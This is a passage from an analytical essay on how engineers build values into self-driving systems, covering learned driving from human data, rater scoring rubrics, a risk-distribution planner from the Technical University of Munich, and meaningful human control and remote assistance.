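Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy thinks engineers should not write such numbers at all. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes his remark that self-driving cars constantly face "mini-trolley problems" and his claim that training on human data aligns their values with people's. In a talk transcribed in CEO Interviews' *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025), he says that braking early is slow and braking late is uncomfortable, and that the right balance varies with speed and situation in ways that are hard to write in code. He also shows a car waiting for the last of a group of chickens to cross, though there was no risk of a collision.

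People can recognize good braking without being able to write a formula for it, but the engineers still make value judgments, starting with the choice of data. Tesla's fleet produces the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, far more than the company can store. Elluswamy says that Tesla uses triggers and small neural networks to pick out the rare scenes worth keeping. The company also replays old failures to see whether a newer network handles them better. In one case, someone had to decide that a car had passed "a bit too close" to a pedestrian. The newer network moved aside much earlier.

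Other systems learn from human takeovers. *Improving While Deployed* (2026), for example, trains an end-to-end driving model that proposes several paths, which a second network scores. In training, the six seconds of driving before a takeover count as a bad example, while the person's driving afterwards and the system's uneventful driving count as good ones. This is a clever way to get training data without labeling it by hand. But a person may take over because the car is about to hit something, or because they are tired of waiting behind a bicycle. If the training treats both alike, the car will learn from impatient drivers to wait less for cyclists.

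Waymo's researchers ask raters for their judgments directly. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 4,021 driving clips of rare situations, such as a flock of birds on the road or a falling scooter. For each clip used for scoring, trained raters chose three possible five-second paths, at least one of them good, and marked each out of 10, deducting 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters may deduct more when a path has several faults.

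End-to-end learning was supposed to make weights like these deductions unnecessary. A path with one safety fault scores 8, and so does one that brakes needlessly and makes slow progress. Near misses count as safety faults, so a path whose only fault is a near miss scores above the 6 that Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for safe driving. Breaking the law loses a path as many points as endangering someone. A car's own path gets the score of the rated path it most resembles, with a steep reduction if it strays too far from that path. The score never falls below 4, so an unusual path and a disastrous one can both score 4.

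This matters more because developers use the marks to train systems as well as to compare finished ones. Xu and colleagues report that *Poutine* (2025), which won Waymo's 2025 challenge, used the score as its reward. The extra training raised its result from 7.91 to 7.99. The gain was small, but the rubric's weighting of safety against efficiency became part of the system's training objective. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that such ratings depend on the raters' instructions and on how researchers frame the scene.

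Engineers can also train a driving system without examples of human driving. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) does this entirely by trial and reward, partly because human driving data contains so few rare, dangerous scenes. The system's values then come from the reward, so its designers must again decide what to score.

### The Ethical Decision Head

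None of these systems learns from explicitly moral judgments. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, tried to build a component that does. It would take control only when braking could not prevent a collision, and would then choose to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right.

The team wrote 200 such scenarios, each described by 40 numbers, including the car's speed and how many pedestrians were in each direction. A codebook listed two "correct" answers for each scenario. The utilitarian answer was the action that hit the fewest pedestrians, and the Kantian answer was always to stay on course. This Kantian rule is a crude version of Kant's ethics, and the team used it only to check that the training worked.

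Training used reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that developers also use for chatbots. Two college students with no background in ethical theory looked at pairs of outcomes and said which was more ethically appropriate. A reward model learned to predict their choices, using the formula

probability of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

The team then trained the component on the scenarios, with 70% of its reward coming from this model and 30% from fixed safety terms. After two million steps, it gave the utilitarian answer in 42.5% of test scenarios. When the team removed the human feedback and used only the fixed reward, accuracy peaked at 90.3%.

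Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most people, and that the component faithfully learned "human ethics as humans practice it". The evidence does not support this. More likely, the reward model learned badly from too little data. The component never swerved left, although that was the correct answer in half the scenarios, yet it often swerved right, which a preference for inaction cannot explain. Self-sacrifice cannot explain it either, because the codebook counts only pedestrians, so a car that endangered its passengers to spare pedestrians would usually match the utilitarian answer. The team's training curves also support the explanation of poor learning, since the component's performance by the codebook kept falling after the learned reward had levelled off.

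The two accuracy figures may not be comparable either. There were 40 test scenarios, so 42.5% is 17, but no whole number out of 40 gives 90.3%. The component also, predictably, matched the codebook better without people who had never been asked to follow it. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that two raters cannot represent people in general, and that they kept no statistics on agreement among the people applying the codebook. The study is more useful as a warning that a learned moral component's failure can look like a moral view.

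### Language models and the average respondent

Some driving systems, such as Poutine, start from a large language model already trained on a great deal of human writing. Such models may learn people's moral judgments without special training. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 versions of language models, from 270 million to about a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on crash dilemmas like those in the Moral Machine survey.

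Each model faced 5,000 or 10,000 dilemmas that varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. For each factor, Takemoto calculated how much it changed the model's choices with everything else equal. If a model spares young people 60% of the time and old people 40% of the time, for example, the effect of age is 20 percentage points. The distance between a model and the human average is then

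D = √(sum of the nine squared differences between the model's effects and the human effects)

Larger models were closer to the human average, with their distance from it, D, roughly proportional to size to the power −0.10. A model ten times as large is about 21% closer, and halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times as large. Size accounted for about half the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially the smaller ones.

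The trend is clear, but being closer to the human average does not make a model more ethical. If the average respondent gives social status some weight, a model that ignores status will count as further from people, though many would think it fairer. Two models can also have the same D when one differs from people over pets and the other over women and men. Takemoto notes that the survey's respondents were mostly from Western countries and that the average is not a universal moral standard. The sizes of the commercial models are estimates, and larger models tend to differ from smaller ones in other ways, such as how much computing went into them. The models also answered written questions in which deaths were certain, which is a very different task from choosing a speed near a parked van, where harm is only possible.

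### Whether learning avoids choosing a theory

Learning values from people is attractive because engineers then do not have to choose a moral theory. Philosophers disagree about these theories, so engineers who write rules or costs impose a disputed view on everyone. Ordinary people deal with traffic every day without a theory, and a car can learn from them.

This assumes that the engineers' choice of whom to sample and how to combine the answers makes no moral difference. The sources of data described above are all selective. Takeover records come from people in the car and leave out the cyclist in front of it. Mbrice and colleagues excluded anyone who had studied ethics because they wanted untrained intuitions, but another team might reasonably have preferred people who had thought about the question. Sampling may matter less for basic driving skill. A version of Poutine trained only on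 videos from Japan scored 7.74 on Waymo's test, against 8.12 for one trained on Waymo's data as well. Much of good driving evidently carries over between countries, though such a score would barely reflect differences in how people treat cyclists.

Engineers also have to decide whether a system should learn from what people do or from what they approve of. Xu and colleagues measured how closely 19 systems matched the recorded driving and how highly raters scored them. The two measures agreed only roughly, and one of the systems that best matched the recordings had one of the lower rater scores. A system that copies drivers will learn to speed and roll through stop signs, which many of those drivers would not defend if asked.

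Combining the answers takes another moral judgment. Suppose engineers ask 90 drivers and 10 cyclists how much room a car should leave when passing a bicycle, and every driver says 1 metre and every cyclist says 2. The average over all 100 people is 1.1 metres. If drivers and cyclists count equally as groups, it is 1.5. If nobody should have to accept less room than they think safe, the answer is 2. Choosing among these figures means deciding whether to give each person equal weight, balance the interests of the two groups or protect the people most at risk. Philosophers disagree about that for much the same reasons they disagree about ethical theories.

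Averaging can produce a path that nobody wants. If half the drivers in a training set wait behind an obstacle and half pass it wide, the average path runs straight between the two, like the Stanford car that nearly hit the cones. Modern systems can avoid this by scoring several distinct paths and picking one, but this can leave a minority of raters with no influence. If 70% of raters prefer passing and 30% prefer waiting, the formula in the Ethical Decision Head gives passing a reward about 0.85 higher, so a car that always takes the path with the highest reward will pass every time.

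A defender of learning could reply that rules and costs also reflect somebody's choices, usually those of a few engineers, and that data from millions of drivers at least draw on more people. This is a good reason to use learning where people broadly agree but cannot state the rule, such as how early to brake. When people disagree, the argument is poor because outsiders cannot easily find that disagreement in the training data. A company could let its cars learn braking from human drivers but publish a fixed constraint on how much room they leave cyclists, so that cyclists could dispute it.

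## Dividing risk among road users

A planner can achieve a low total risk by leaving most of the danger with cyclists and pedestrians. To address this, engineers at the Technical University of Munich wrote a planner that estimates the risk to each person separately and scores how evenly a path divides it. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes the planner, whose code is publicly available. Their approach follows recommendations by a European Union expert group and replaces the trolley question of who should die with the question of how much risk each person should bear.

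### Estimating the risk to each person

The planner repeats four steps ten times a second:

1. It generates many possible paths for the next two seconds and estimates how much risk each path creates for every road user nearby.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity.
3. It takes the paths in the best level available and scores them with a cost function.
4. It picks the path with the lowest cost.

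The planner generates the paths by combining several sideways shifts with several target speeds. A neural network predicts a cloud of possible positions for each road user, centred on the most likely one. The probability of a collision is roughly the share of that cloud that the car's body would overlap.

The planner then estimates how badly a collision would hurt each person, on a scale from 0 (no injury) to 1. The team fitted this harm model to US crash records, measuring harm as the probability of a serious or worse injury. The estimate depends on the speeds and masses of the two parties, the angle of the collision, which part of the vehicle is hit, and whether the person is inside a vehicle.

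Mass matters because the lighter party's speed changes more in a collision. Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 14 metres per second runs into the back of a cyclist travelling at 5 metres per second, who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle. Under the model's formula, the cyclist's speed changes by about 8.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. The model also assigns more harm to an unprotected person than to a protected one for the same change in speed.

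The team deliberately left out age, gender and damage to property, and declined to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong injury. The model also omits helmets, so the planner has no basis for steering towards the motorcyclist who wears one in Goodall's example.

Multiplying probability by harm gives the person's risk at each moment along the path. The planner uses the highest of these values as that person's risk for the whole path.

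### The maximum acceptable risk

The lowest validity level contains paths the car physically cannot drive. The next level contains paths that run into something, and the one above that contains paths whose risk exceeds a fixed limit, the maximum acceptable risk. Paths that pass every check are valid. The planner chooses a path that exceeds the risk limit only if no valid path exists, and it then considers only risk, not comfort or travel time. It therefore always has an action available, unlike a planner that treats every rule as a hard constraint.

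Geisslinger's dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), shows the effect of the limit in a simulation. A car comes up behind a slow scooter on a rural road with trucks approaching in the other lane. Without a limit, the car overtakes, because driving below its target speed counts for more than the extra risk. With a limit of one in ten million and the same weights, it stays behind, even though it has no specific rule about overtaking scooters. This works only if the planner looks far enough ahead. If it looks ahead one second instead of two, the car may start to overtake before the software can detect the danger.

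Public authorities already accept some risk in exchange for mobility when they set a speed limit, though they rarely quantify that risk. Geisslinger and colleagues suggest using the safety of human drivers as a first indication of the right limit on risk, but expect people to demand much more of automated vehicles. A companion paper, *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning*, proposes weighing risks against benefits, as regulators do when they approve medicines.

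A stricter limit does not always make the car safer. In Geisslinger's simulations, total harm was the sum of the 0-to-1 harm scores from all the crashes. It fell from 15.21 with no limit to 12.00 with a limit of one in 100,000, but rose to 12.73 with a limit of one in a million. One reason is that the other vehicles did not react to the car, so slowing down or stopping could cause a crash.

The limit also applies to each path separately. If a hundred automated vehicles pass a cyclist on her way to work, she could bear nearly a hundred times the acceptable risk without any of them exceeding the limit. The radiation protection model Goodall cites deals with this by limiting each person's total exposure, but a single car has no way to count the others that have already passed the cyclist.

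### Four principles in one score

For valid paths, the cost function adds up costs for risk, comfort and mobility. The risk cost combines four principles. In the formulas below, n is the number of people, R is a person's risk and H is the harm that person would suffer in a collision.

Total risk: T = (sum of everyone's R) ÷ n

Inequality: E = (sum of the differences in R between every two people) ÷ (number of pairs)

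Worst-off: W = (largest H)^γ

Responsibility: B = sum of each person's r × R

T is the average risk. The number of people is the same on every path, so the path with the lowest average risk also has the lowest total. E is zero when everyone bears the same risk. W adapts an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society gives priority to its worst-off members. W depends only on the greatest possible harm, however unlikely. The exponent γ, which is at least 1, shrinks W to a size comparable with the risks.

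In B, r is the share of responsibility that a person bears for the danger, from 0 up to but not including 1. The complete risk cost, as the dissertation gives it, is

risk cost = w₁ × T + w₂ × E + w₃ × W − (w₁ ÷ n) × B

The minus sign means that a person's risk counts for less if they are responsible for it. Together, the first and last terms equal w₁ ÷ n times the sum of everyone's (1 − r) × R. If a cyclist has an r of 0.3, these terms count 70% of the risk to that cyclist. Since r is always below 1, these terms never count a person's risk as zero or as a benefit.

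The team meant the formula to prevent the planner from ever seeking to endanger a responsible person, but the 2022 paper subtracts w₁ × B without dividing it by n. The two terms then multiply a person's risk by w₁ × (1 ÷ n − r), which is negative whenever r is greater than 1 ÷ n. With five people in the scene, the planner would get a better score on these terms by endangering anyone more than 20% responsible. Geisslinger adds the division in the dissertation, warning that negative costs could turn into punishment.

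### Passing the cyclist, close or wide

The following invented numbers show how total risk and equality can conflict. The car passing the cyclist has one occupant, and for now the calculation leaves out people in oncoming vehicles.

| | Close pass | Wide pass |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the car's occupant | 0.0002 | 0.0010 |
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.0014 | 0.0010 |
| Average risk (T) | 0.0008 | 0.0010 |
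| Inequality (E) | 0.0012 | 0 |

If only total risk counts, the car passes close. If total risk and equality have equal weights of 1, the close pass costs 0.0008 + 0.0012 = 0.0020 and the wide pass costs 0.0010, so the car passes wide. The choice flips when the extra inequality of the close pass exactly cancels its advantage in average risk:

w₂ × 0.0012 = w₁ × 0.0002

This happens when the weight on equality is one sixth of the weight on total risk. If an engineer sets the weight on equality slightly lower, every car in the fleet will pass close to the cyclist.

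The result also depends on whom the planner counts. Suppose it also counts a driver in the oncoming lane, who bears no risk if the car passes close and a risk of 0.0010 if it passes wide. The close pass now has an average risk of about 0.00053 and an inequality of about 0.00093, while the figures for the wide pass are still 0.0010 and 0. The planner now chooses the wide pass only when the weight on equality reaches half the weight on total risk, which is three times the weight required before the driver was counted.

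The worst-off principle does not necessarily help the cyclist. If hitting the cyclist would cause a harm of 0.7 and a head-on collision would cause the car's occupant a harm of 0.8, this principle favors the close pass, even if a head-on collision is far less likely.

The maximum acceptable risk could determine what the car does before any of these weights apply. A limit of 0.0012 per person rules out the close pass. A limit of 0.0005 rules out both passes, so the car waits behind the cyclist, provided that waiting is within the limit.

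### Testing on 2,000 simulated scenes

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated urban, rural and highway scenes. Some came from recorded traffic, and researchers designed others by hand to be dangerous. The team compared the planner with a selfish one, which minimized only the automated vehicle's own risk, and a standard one, whose objective did not include risk.

The test gave equal weight to every principle except responsibility, which the team left out. The other road users in the simulation followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so only the car could avoid a collision. A vehicle behind might run slowly into it, which a human driver would normally avoid. Assigning blame to the other road users would therefore have been meaningless.

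The team examined the 100 highest risks under each planner, because most of the rest were close to zero. The standard planner produced the highest risks for everyone. The ethical planner exposed the automated vehicle to about as much risk as the selfish one did, but exposed other road users, vulnerable ones in particular, to much less.

Geisslinger later repeated the test with weights taken from an online survey (0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off), and also tested each principle alone in the dissertation. The table shows the total harm from simulated crashes. The figures for people in other vehicles are the harm to everyone outside the car minus the harm to vulnerable road users.

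| Planner | Automated vehicle | Vulnerable road users | People in other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Ethical, with survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

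Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner reduced harm to vulnerable road users by 56% and increased harm to the automated vehicle by 6%. Harm to people in other vehicles rose by about a third, but this increase isn't visible in the dissertation's combined figure for all third parties. Total harm barely changed, so the ethical planner mostly shifted harm from vulnerable road users to people in vehicles, which may well be fair.

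Combining the principles also added little to minimizing total risk alone. The total-risk planner caused slightly less harm overall than the combination and only slightly more to vulnerable road users. Most of the protection came from considering other people's risk at all. The equality principle alone protected vulnerable road users best but greatly increased harm to the automated vehicle, and the worst-off principle alone did almost as badly as the standard planner.

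These comparisons rest on few crashes. One person's harm cannot exceed 1, so two or three very serious collisions could account for the whole difference in harm to vulnerable road users between the selfish and ethical planners. The scenes were also much harder than ordinary driving. In a 2023 planning competition on the same simulation platform, even the winning programs solved at most half of the scenes.

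### Later studies and road tests

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, add a similar risk cost to a system that learns by trial and reward. They argue that planners like the Munich one often need careful tuning. Their system earns rewards for meeting ordinary driving goals, and training tries to keep its accumulated risk cost below a threshold. If the cost exceeds it, the penalty for risk rises automatically. Training also replays rare, dangerous moments more often than ordinary ones.

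In tests on recorded traffic with cars, cyclists and pedestrians, the system created less risk than the alternatives and still drove well. It replaces a penalty set by hand with a threshold, which somebody still has to choose. To predict where pedestrians and cyclists would go, Li and Okhrin took the later movements shown in the recordings and added random error. A car on the road does not have that information, so the system may protect pedestrians and cyclists less well in practice.

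Tolksdorf and colleagues criticize the Munich planner for estimating every risk from the automated vehicle's point of view. Suppose the car overtakes another driver through that driver's blind spot and cuts in ahead. Its sensors track the other vehicle throughout, so the move looks safe, but the other driver does not know the car is there and may move into its path.

In 683 simulated scenes, a planner minimized risk from the car's perspective, risk from the perspective of other road users, or the average of the two. Compared with using the car's perspective alone, minimizing the average increased the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. At a T-junction, for example, the car waited for another vehicle to pass instead of turning in front of it. Using only the other road users' perspective put the car in considerable danger without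 consistently making others much safer than the average did.

This supports the Munich team's finding that a car can protect others with a modest disadvantage to itself. But Tolksdorf and colleagues had to set by hand how uncertain other people were about the car's movements, since few models can predict this. They also overstate their criticism of the Munich planner when they write that it ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each party. Its harm model includes mass and protection, although the planner does ignore differences in what each party knows.

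Both Munich tests were simulations. TUM (2023) announced plans to test the software on the road in its research vehicle, EDGAR, a converted Volkswagen van. All About Industries' *Autonomous driving testing methodology trialed under real traffic conditions* reports that EDGAR has completed a drive in Berlin under level 4 conditions, but nobody appears to have published a road test of the ethical planner itself. The planner's speed could be an obstacle. The dissertation's prototype needed about 2.7 milliseconds per path on one core of a laptop processor. At that rate, 100 paths take 0.27 seconds, nearly three times the tenth of a second available. Faster code that evaluates several paths at once could probably bring this within the limit. Most of the extra time goes on estimating collisions and harm, and the ethical scoring adds almost nothing.

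### Errors in the estimates of harm

Even if the planner's principles are sound, an error in its harm model changes how it divides risk. The US crash records, for example, made a collision on the driver's side look worse than the same collision on the passenger's side, because every moving car has a driver but many have no front passenger. A planner that used the raw figures would have taken less care to avoid the passenger's side, including when somebody was sitting there. The team noticed this and made the model symmetrical.

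Other errors are harder to correct. The planner has no information about how many people are in another car or where they sit. It accounts for uncertainty about where people will go but not about whether the sensors have detected them correctly, so a pedestrian whom the sensors miss has no risk score. Geisslinger notes that perception software may detect some groups of people less reliably than others. Leaving personal characteristics out of the harm model would not protect those groups from being missed. The predicted positions can also include places where a vehicle could not drive, such as beyond the edge of the road, which makes the planner underestimate the probability of a collision on the road.

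Measuring harm by the probability of serious injury avoids the need to rank deaths against lifelong injuries. But it treats a collision that would almost certainly break someone's leg badly much like one that would almost certainly kill them, even though most people would want the car to avoid the fatal one.

### Computing blame

Geisslinger and colleagues consider responsibility for two reasons. They think it unfair for careful people to bear risks that others create, and they worry that pedestrians will step in front of automated vehicles on purpose, knowing that the vehicles will stop.

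The planner calculates the area that each road user could reach while obeying traffic rules. If a possible collision lies outside a cyclist's area, the planner assigns responsibility for it to the cyclist. It also assigns some responsibility to a driver who runs into the vehicle ahead, and a small amount to everyone in a motor vehicle, because heavy, fast vehicles make the road more dangerous.

This works for a cyclist who runs a red light, but the planner detects only part of most scenes. A driver who swerves across a line may be avoiding a child whom the automated vehicle cannot detect, and the planner would assign fault to that driver for doing the right thing. The team's own example is a pedestrian who runs into the road to escape an attacker. The team also does not say how much responsibility each violation deserves. Geisslinger suggests only that failing to signal is less serious than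 running a red light.

How much responsibility the planner assigns to the cyclist can change what the car does. In the invented example with two people, suppose the planner judges the cyclist half responsible (r = 0.5). The discounted average risk is then 0.00045 for the close pass and 0.00075 for the wide one. The car would pass wide only if the weight on equality were at least 0.25 times the weight on total risk, and in the survey weights this ratio is about 0.22. If the planner used only these two principles, the car would therefore pass wide of a blameless cyclist but close to one who had broken a rule.

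A defender of the responsibility principle could argue that somebody has to bear the danger, and that it is fairer to put it on the person who caused it. That is reasonable when two adults have equal protection, but much less so when one person is a child on a bicycle, who may not know the rule, and the other is in a car with airbags. No test has covered the principle, so the safest course for now would be to leave it out.

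### Whether equal risk is fair

A planner can reduce inequality in risk by making the safer person less safe. Suppose one path exposes a cyclist to a risk of 0.0010 and the car's occupant to 0.0002, while a second path doubles the occupant's risk to 0.0004 and leaves the cyclist's unchanged. The second path reduces the difference between them from 0.0008 to 0.0006 and raises the average risk only from 0.0006 to 0.0007. If the planner minimizes the sum of the average and the difference, weighted equally, it selects the second path because its sum is 0.0013 rather than 0.0014.

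Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. In this formula, the problem arises whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on total risk. The equal weights in the 2022 test are above that threshold, and the later survey weights are below it. The terms for mobility and comfort might still rule out the worse path, but a fair planner should not depend on them to do so.

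More fundamentally, equal risk may be unfair because it ignores who creates the danger and who benefits. In the wide pass, the cyclist and the car's occupant each bear a risk of 0.0010, but the car creates nearly all of the danger and its occupant gets all of the benefit, a quicker journey. We usually expect someone who brings a hazard to a shared place to bear more than half of the risk. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that the danger comes from cars, and write that there would hardly be any traffic deaths without motor vehicles.

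Their remedy is to assign a small amount of responsibility to everyone in a motor vehicle, which slightly reduces the weight given to the occupant's own risk. But it also reduces the weight given to an oncoming driver's risk by a similar amount if the cars have similar mass, even though that driver did not choose the overtaking manoeuvre. The maximum acceptable risk protects the cyclist more directly. If the limit on risk to people outside the car were strict enough, the car would have to wait, however evenly the two passes divided the risk.

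According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) object more broadly, in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose one another. The second objection is true but not very damaging, because the planner uses weights to deal with such conflicts. The first is more serious. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, which affect people's prospects over a whole life. The planner applies his worst-off principle to a two-second path and ignores how likely the worst outcome is. In one of Geisslinger's examples, the principle selects guaranteed harms of 0.6 and 0.5 to two people over a 50% chance that each suffers a harm of 1. That choice can be defended, but the reason would have to come from outside Rawls's theory of institutions.

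### Who sets the weights

In *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*, an abstract of her dissertation, Poszler (2024) writes that programmed driving decisions essentially determine what counts as a fair distribution of risk. In the Munich planner, this depends largely on the weights. The 2022 paper leaves the weights and the maximum acceptable risk to "a social consensus agreed upon by all road users". It also suggests that different countries, cultures or even individuals may want different settings.

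The survey behind the later weights found no such consensus. Participants answered nine questions, each offering two ways to divide risk between two people. They did not know which of the two they would be, an idea also borrowed from Rawls. Geisslinger calculated the weights that best fitted each participant's answers. For four participants in five, some set of weights fitted all nine answers, which suggests that the three principles capture much of how people think about such choices.

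But the weights themselves varied widely. The weight on the worst-off, for example, ranged over about 85 percentage points. The 247 participants whose answers counted were mostly young men and heavily skewed towards Germany, so a more representative group might have disagreed even more. Geisslinger concedes that the average of their weights is a compromise, not a consensus, and proposes asking people in future which settings they could accept. A planner cannot settle who should make the final choice, because that is a political question.

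Even if people agreed on the weights, designers would still have to decide whose risk to count and how to weigh risk against speed. With the survey's average weights for total risk and equality, the car in the invented example passes wide if the planner counts only its occupant and the cyclist, but close if it also counts the oncoming driver. The survey did not ask how much risk people would accept for a faster journey, and Geisslinger set the weight of risk against speed in the simulations by experiment.

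## Keeping a human in the loop

If people cannot agree on the weights in a planner, a company might prefer to keep a human in the loop and leave the hard choices to someone who can see the scene. But the term "human in the loop" covers several different jobs, and some of them leave the person very little to decide.

### Four jobs for a person

| The person's job | Decision left to the person | Time available | Whose values govern |
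|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Whether the vehicle takes the step its software proposes | As long as the vehicle can safely wait | The approver's, among the options the software offers |
| Supervise and intervene | When to overrule the software | Often a second or two, without warning | The engineers', until the person acts |
| Take over on request | How to drive after the request | Several seconds | The engineers' before the request, the driver's afterwards |
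| Give remote assistance | How to answer a question, or which path to suggest | Usually seconds, while the vehicle waits or keeps driving | The operating company's, through its instructions to staff |

Nobody can approve every plan a car makes. A planner that makes twenty plans a second makes 18,000 on a fifteen-minute trip, so companies ask a person to approve only unusual steps, such as driving around an obstruction.

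A driver supervising a system such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) accepts whatever the car does unless they intervene in time. If the car passes a cyclist closely and the driver reacts too late, the engineers' weights determine the distance between them. At level 3, the driver chooses how to drive after taking over, but engineers have already chosen which situations the software hands over and how much warning it gives.

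People outside the vehicle can also have different powers. In *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles distinguishes remote assistants from remote drivers, who steer, brake or accelerate in real time.

### How quickly drivers take over

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined the results of 129 studies, most of them in driving simulators, in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to start steering or braking. They took longer if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road, and less time if the situation was urgent. At 90 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 68 metres in 2.7 seconds.

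Real drivers are probably slower than that figure suggests, because volunteers in a simulator expect something to happen, unlike a commuter on the hundredth uneventful trip. The figure is also an average, and designers have to allow for the slowest drivers. Even a driver who grabs the wheel quickly may react badly if they haven't yet worked out where the cyclist is.

Supervising an automated car gets harder as its software improves. Suppose the system makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles. A driver who covers 12,000 miles a year has to catch about one a year, after months in which watching the road seemed pointless. If engineers improve the system so that it makes mistakes a tenth as often, the driver has to stay alert for about eight years to catch one.

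Researchers have also begun to measure whether drivers who share the driving with software really control the car. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), participants overtook on a simulated two-lane road while software controlled the speed and part of the steering. The researchers combined measurements of the driving with questionnaires about how much control participants felt they had. Both are useful because a driver can feel in control of a car that would not respond in time.

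### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that a person can have access to the controls without being in control. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where critics feared that nobody would answer for unlawful killings. Some critics wanted a person to approve every attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that a person who presses a button when a light comes on may lack the information, options or understanding to control anything. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

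Under the tracking condition, a system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". These reasons can be a designer's or a legislator's, and the person operating the system need not share them. "Responsive" means that the system would behave differently if the reasons or the relevant facts were different. The philosophers describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly but was detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A car that stops at crossings only because it detects painted stripes has the same defect. It would drive on where the paint had worn away, even with a child in the road.

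Under the tracing condition, it must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person involved in designing or using it who meets two requirements:

- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects because of their role.

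The same person has to meet both requirements. Suppose engineers know a system's limits but assume its users will answer for it, while the users accept responsibility but overestimate the system. Then nobody meets both, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the result a responsibility gap.

### A hand on the wheel and an empty seat

*A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla users, lists the kinds of reasons a supervised car should track. They range from moral reasons, such as respect for regulations, to tactical ones, such as when to overtake, to the details of steering. If a driver with both hands on the wheel wants to give a cyclist plenty of room, but the car starts to pass too close and the driver cannot correct it in time, the car has not tracked the driver's reason. It has also not responded to the reasons of designers who wanted cyclists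 to be safe, which would have been another way to meet the condition.

The same car can fail the tracing condition. The driver may believe that it detects every cyclist, while the company knows that it does not but still tells the driver to take responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a driver who died in 2016 when the car's software mistook a white truck for sky. A driver who does not know that software can make such a mistake has little reason to watch for it. Better training and licensing could help, as the philosophers suggest, and so could a system that makes its limits obvious.

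A driverless taxi can pass both the tracking and tracing tests. Tracking requires the car to respond to the reasons behind traffic law and to the safety of the people around it, and tracing requires somebody at the company to understand the car's limits and accept responsibility for it. Waymo's school-bus fault in 2025 was a failure of tracking, because the cars responded to the risk of blocking the bus when they should have responded to the children. A car that reliably stays stopped for the bus passes the tracking test in that situation, even though it too has nobody aboard. Tracing is harder to judge from outside the company. Several committees approved the correction, and a company can divide a decision among so many people that none of them both understands it and feels responsible for it.

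Some engineers have tried to build tracking into the software. The program that Suryana and colleagues tested on the cyclist scene, for example, scored the car's conduct from three people's standpoints. It worked with a planner whose parts engineers could inspect. *CARE Drive* (2026) presents a framework for a harder case, evaluating whether vision-language models respond to human reasons. A natural test is to change one reason, such as a passenger's medical emergency, keep the rest of the scene the same, and see whether the model's choice changes.

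But a system can meet both conditions for meaningful human control and still serve bad ends, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept. They also leave open whose reasons are relevant, so people who disagree about values will disagree about whether a car is under control. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) makes the same point, that tracking "is not value neutral". For example, a car that responded only to its passenger's hurry would track the passenger's reasons but not those of the cyclist in front.

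### What remote assistants do

In February 2026, Senator Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistance. The table combines their replies, including Aurora (2026), with figures on signal delay from *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey). Delays are one-way, in milliseconds (ms).

| Company | Where the assistants work | What they may do | Signal delay |
|---|---|---|---|
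| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | Suggest or approve unusual driving choices | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | Give limited input in unusual situations | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Change the vehicle's path and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
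| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | Answer questions and suggest paths | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | United States | Assess the scene or suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |

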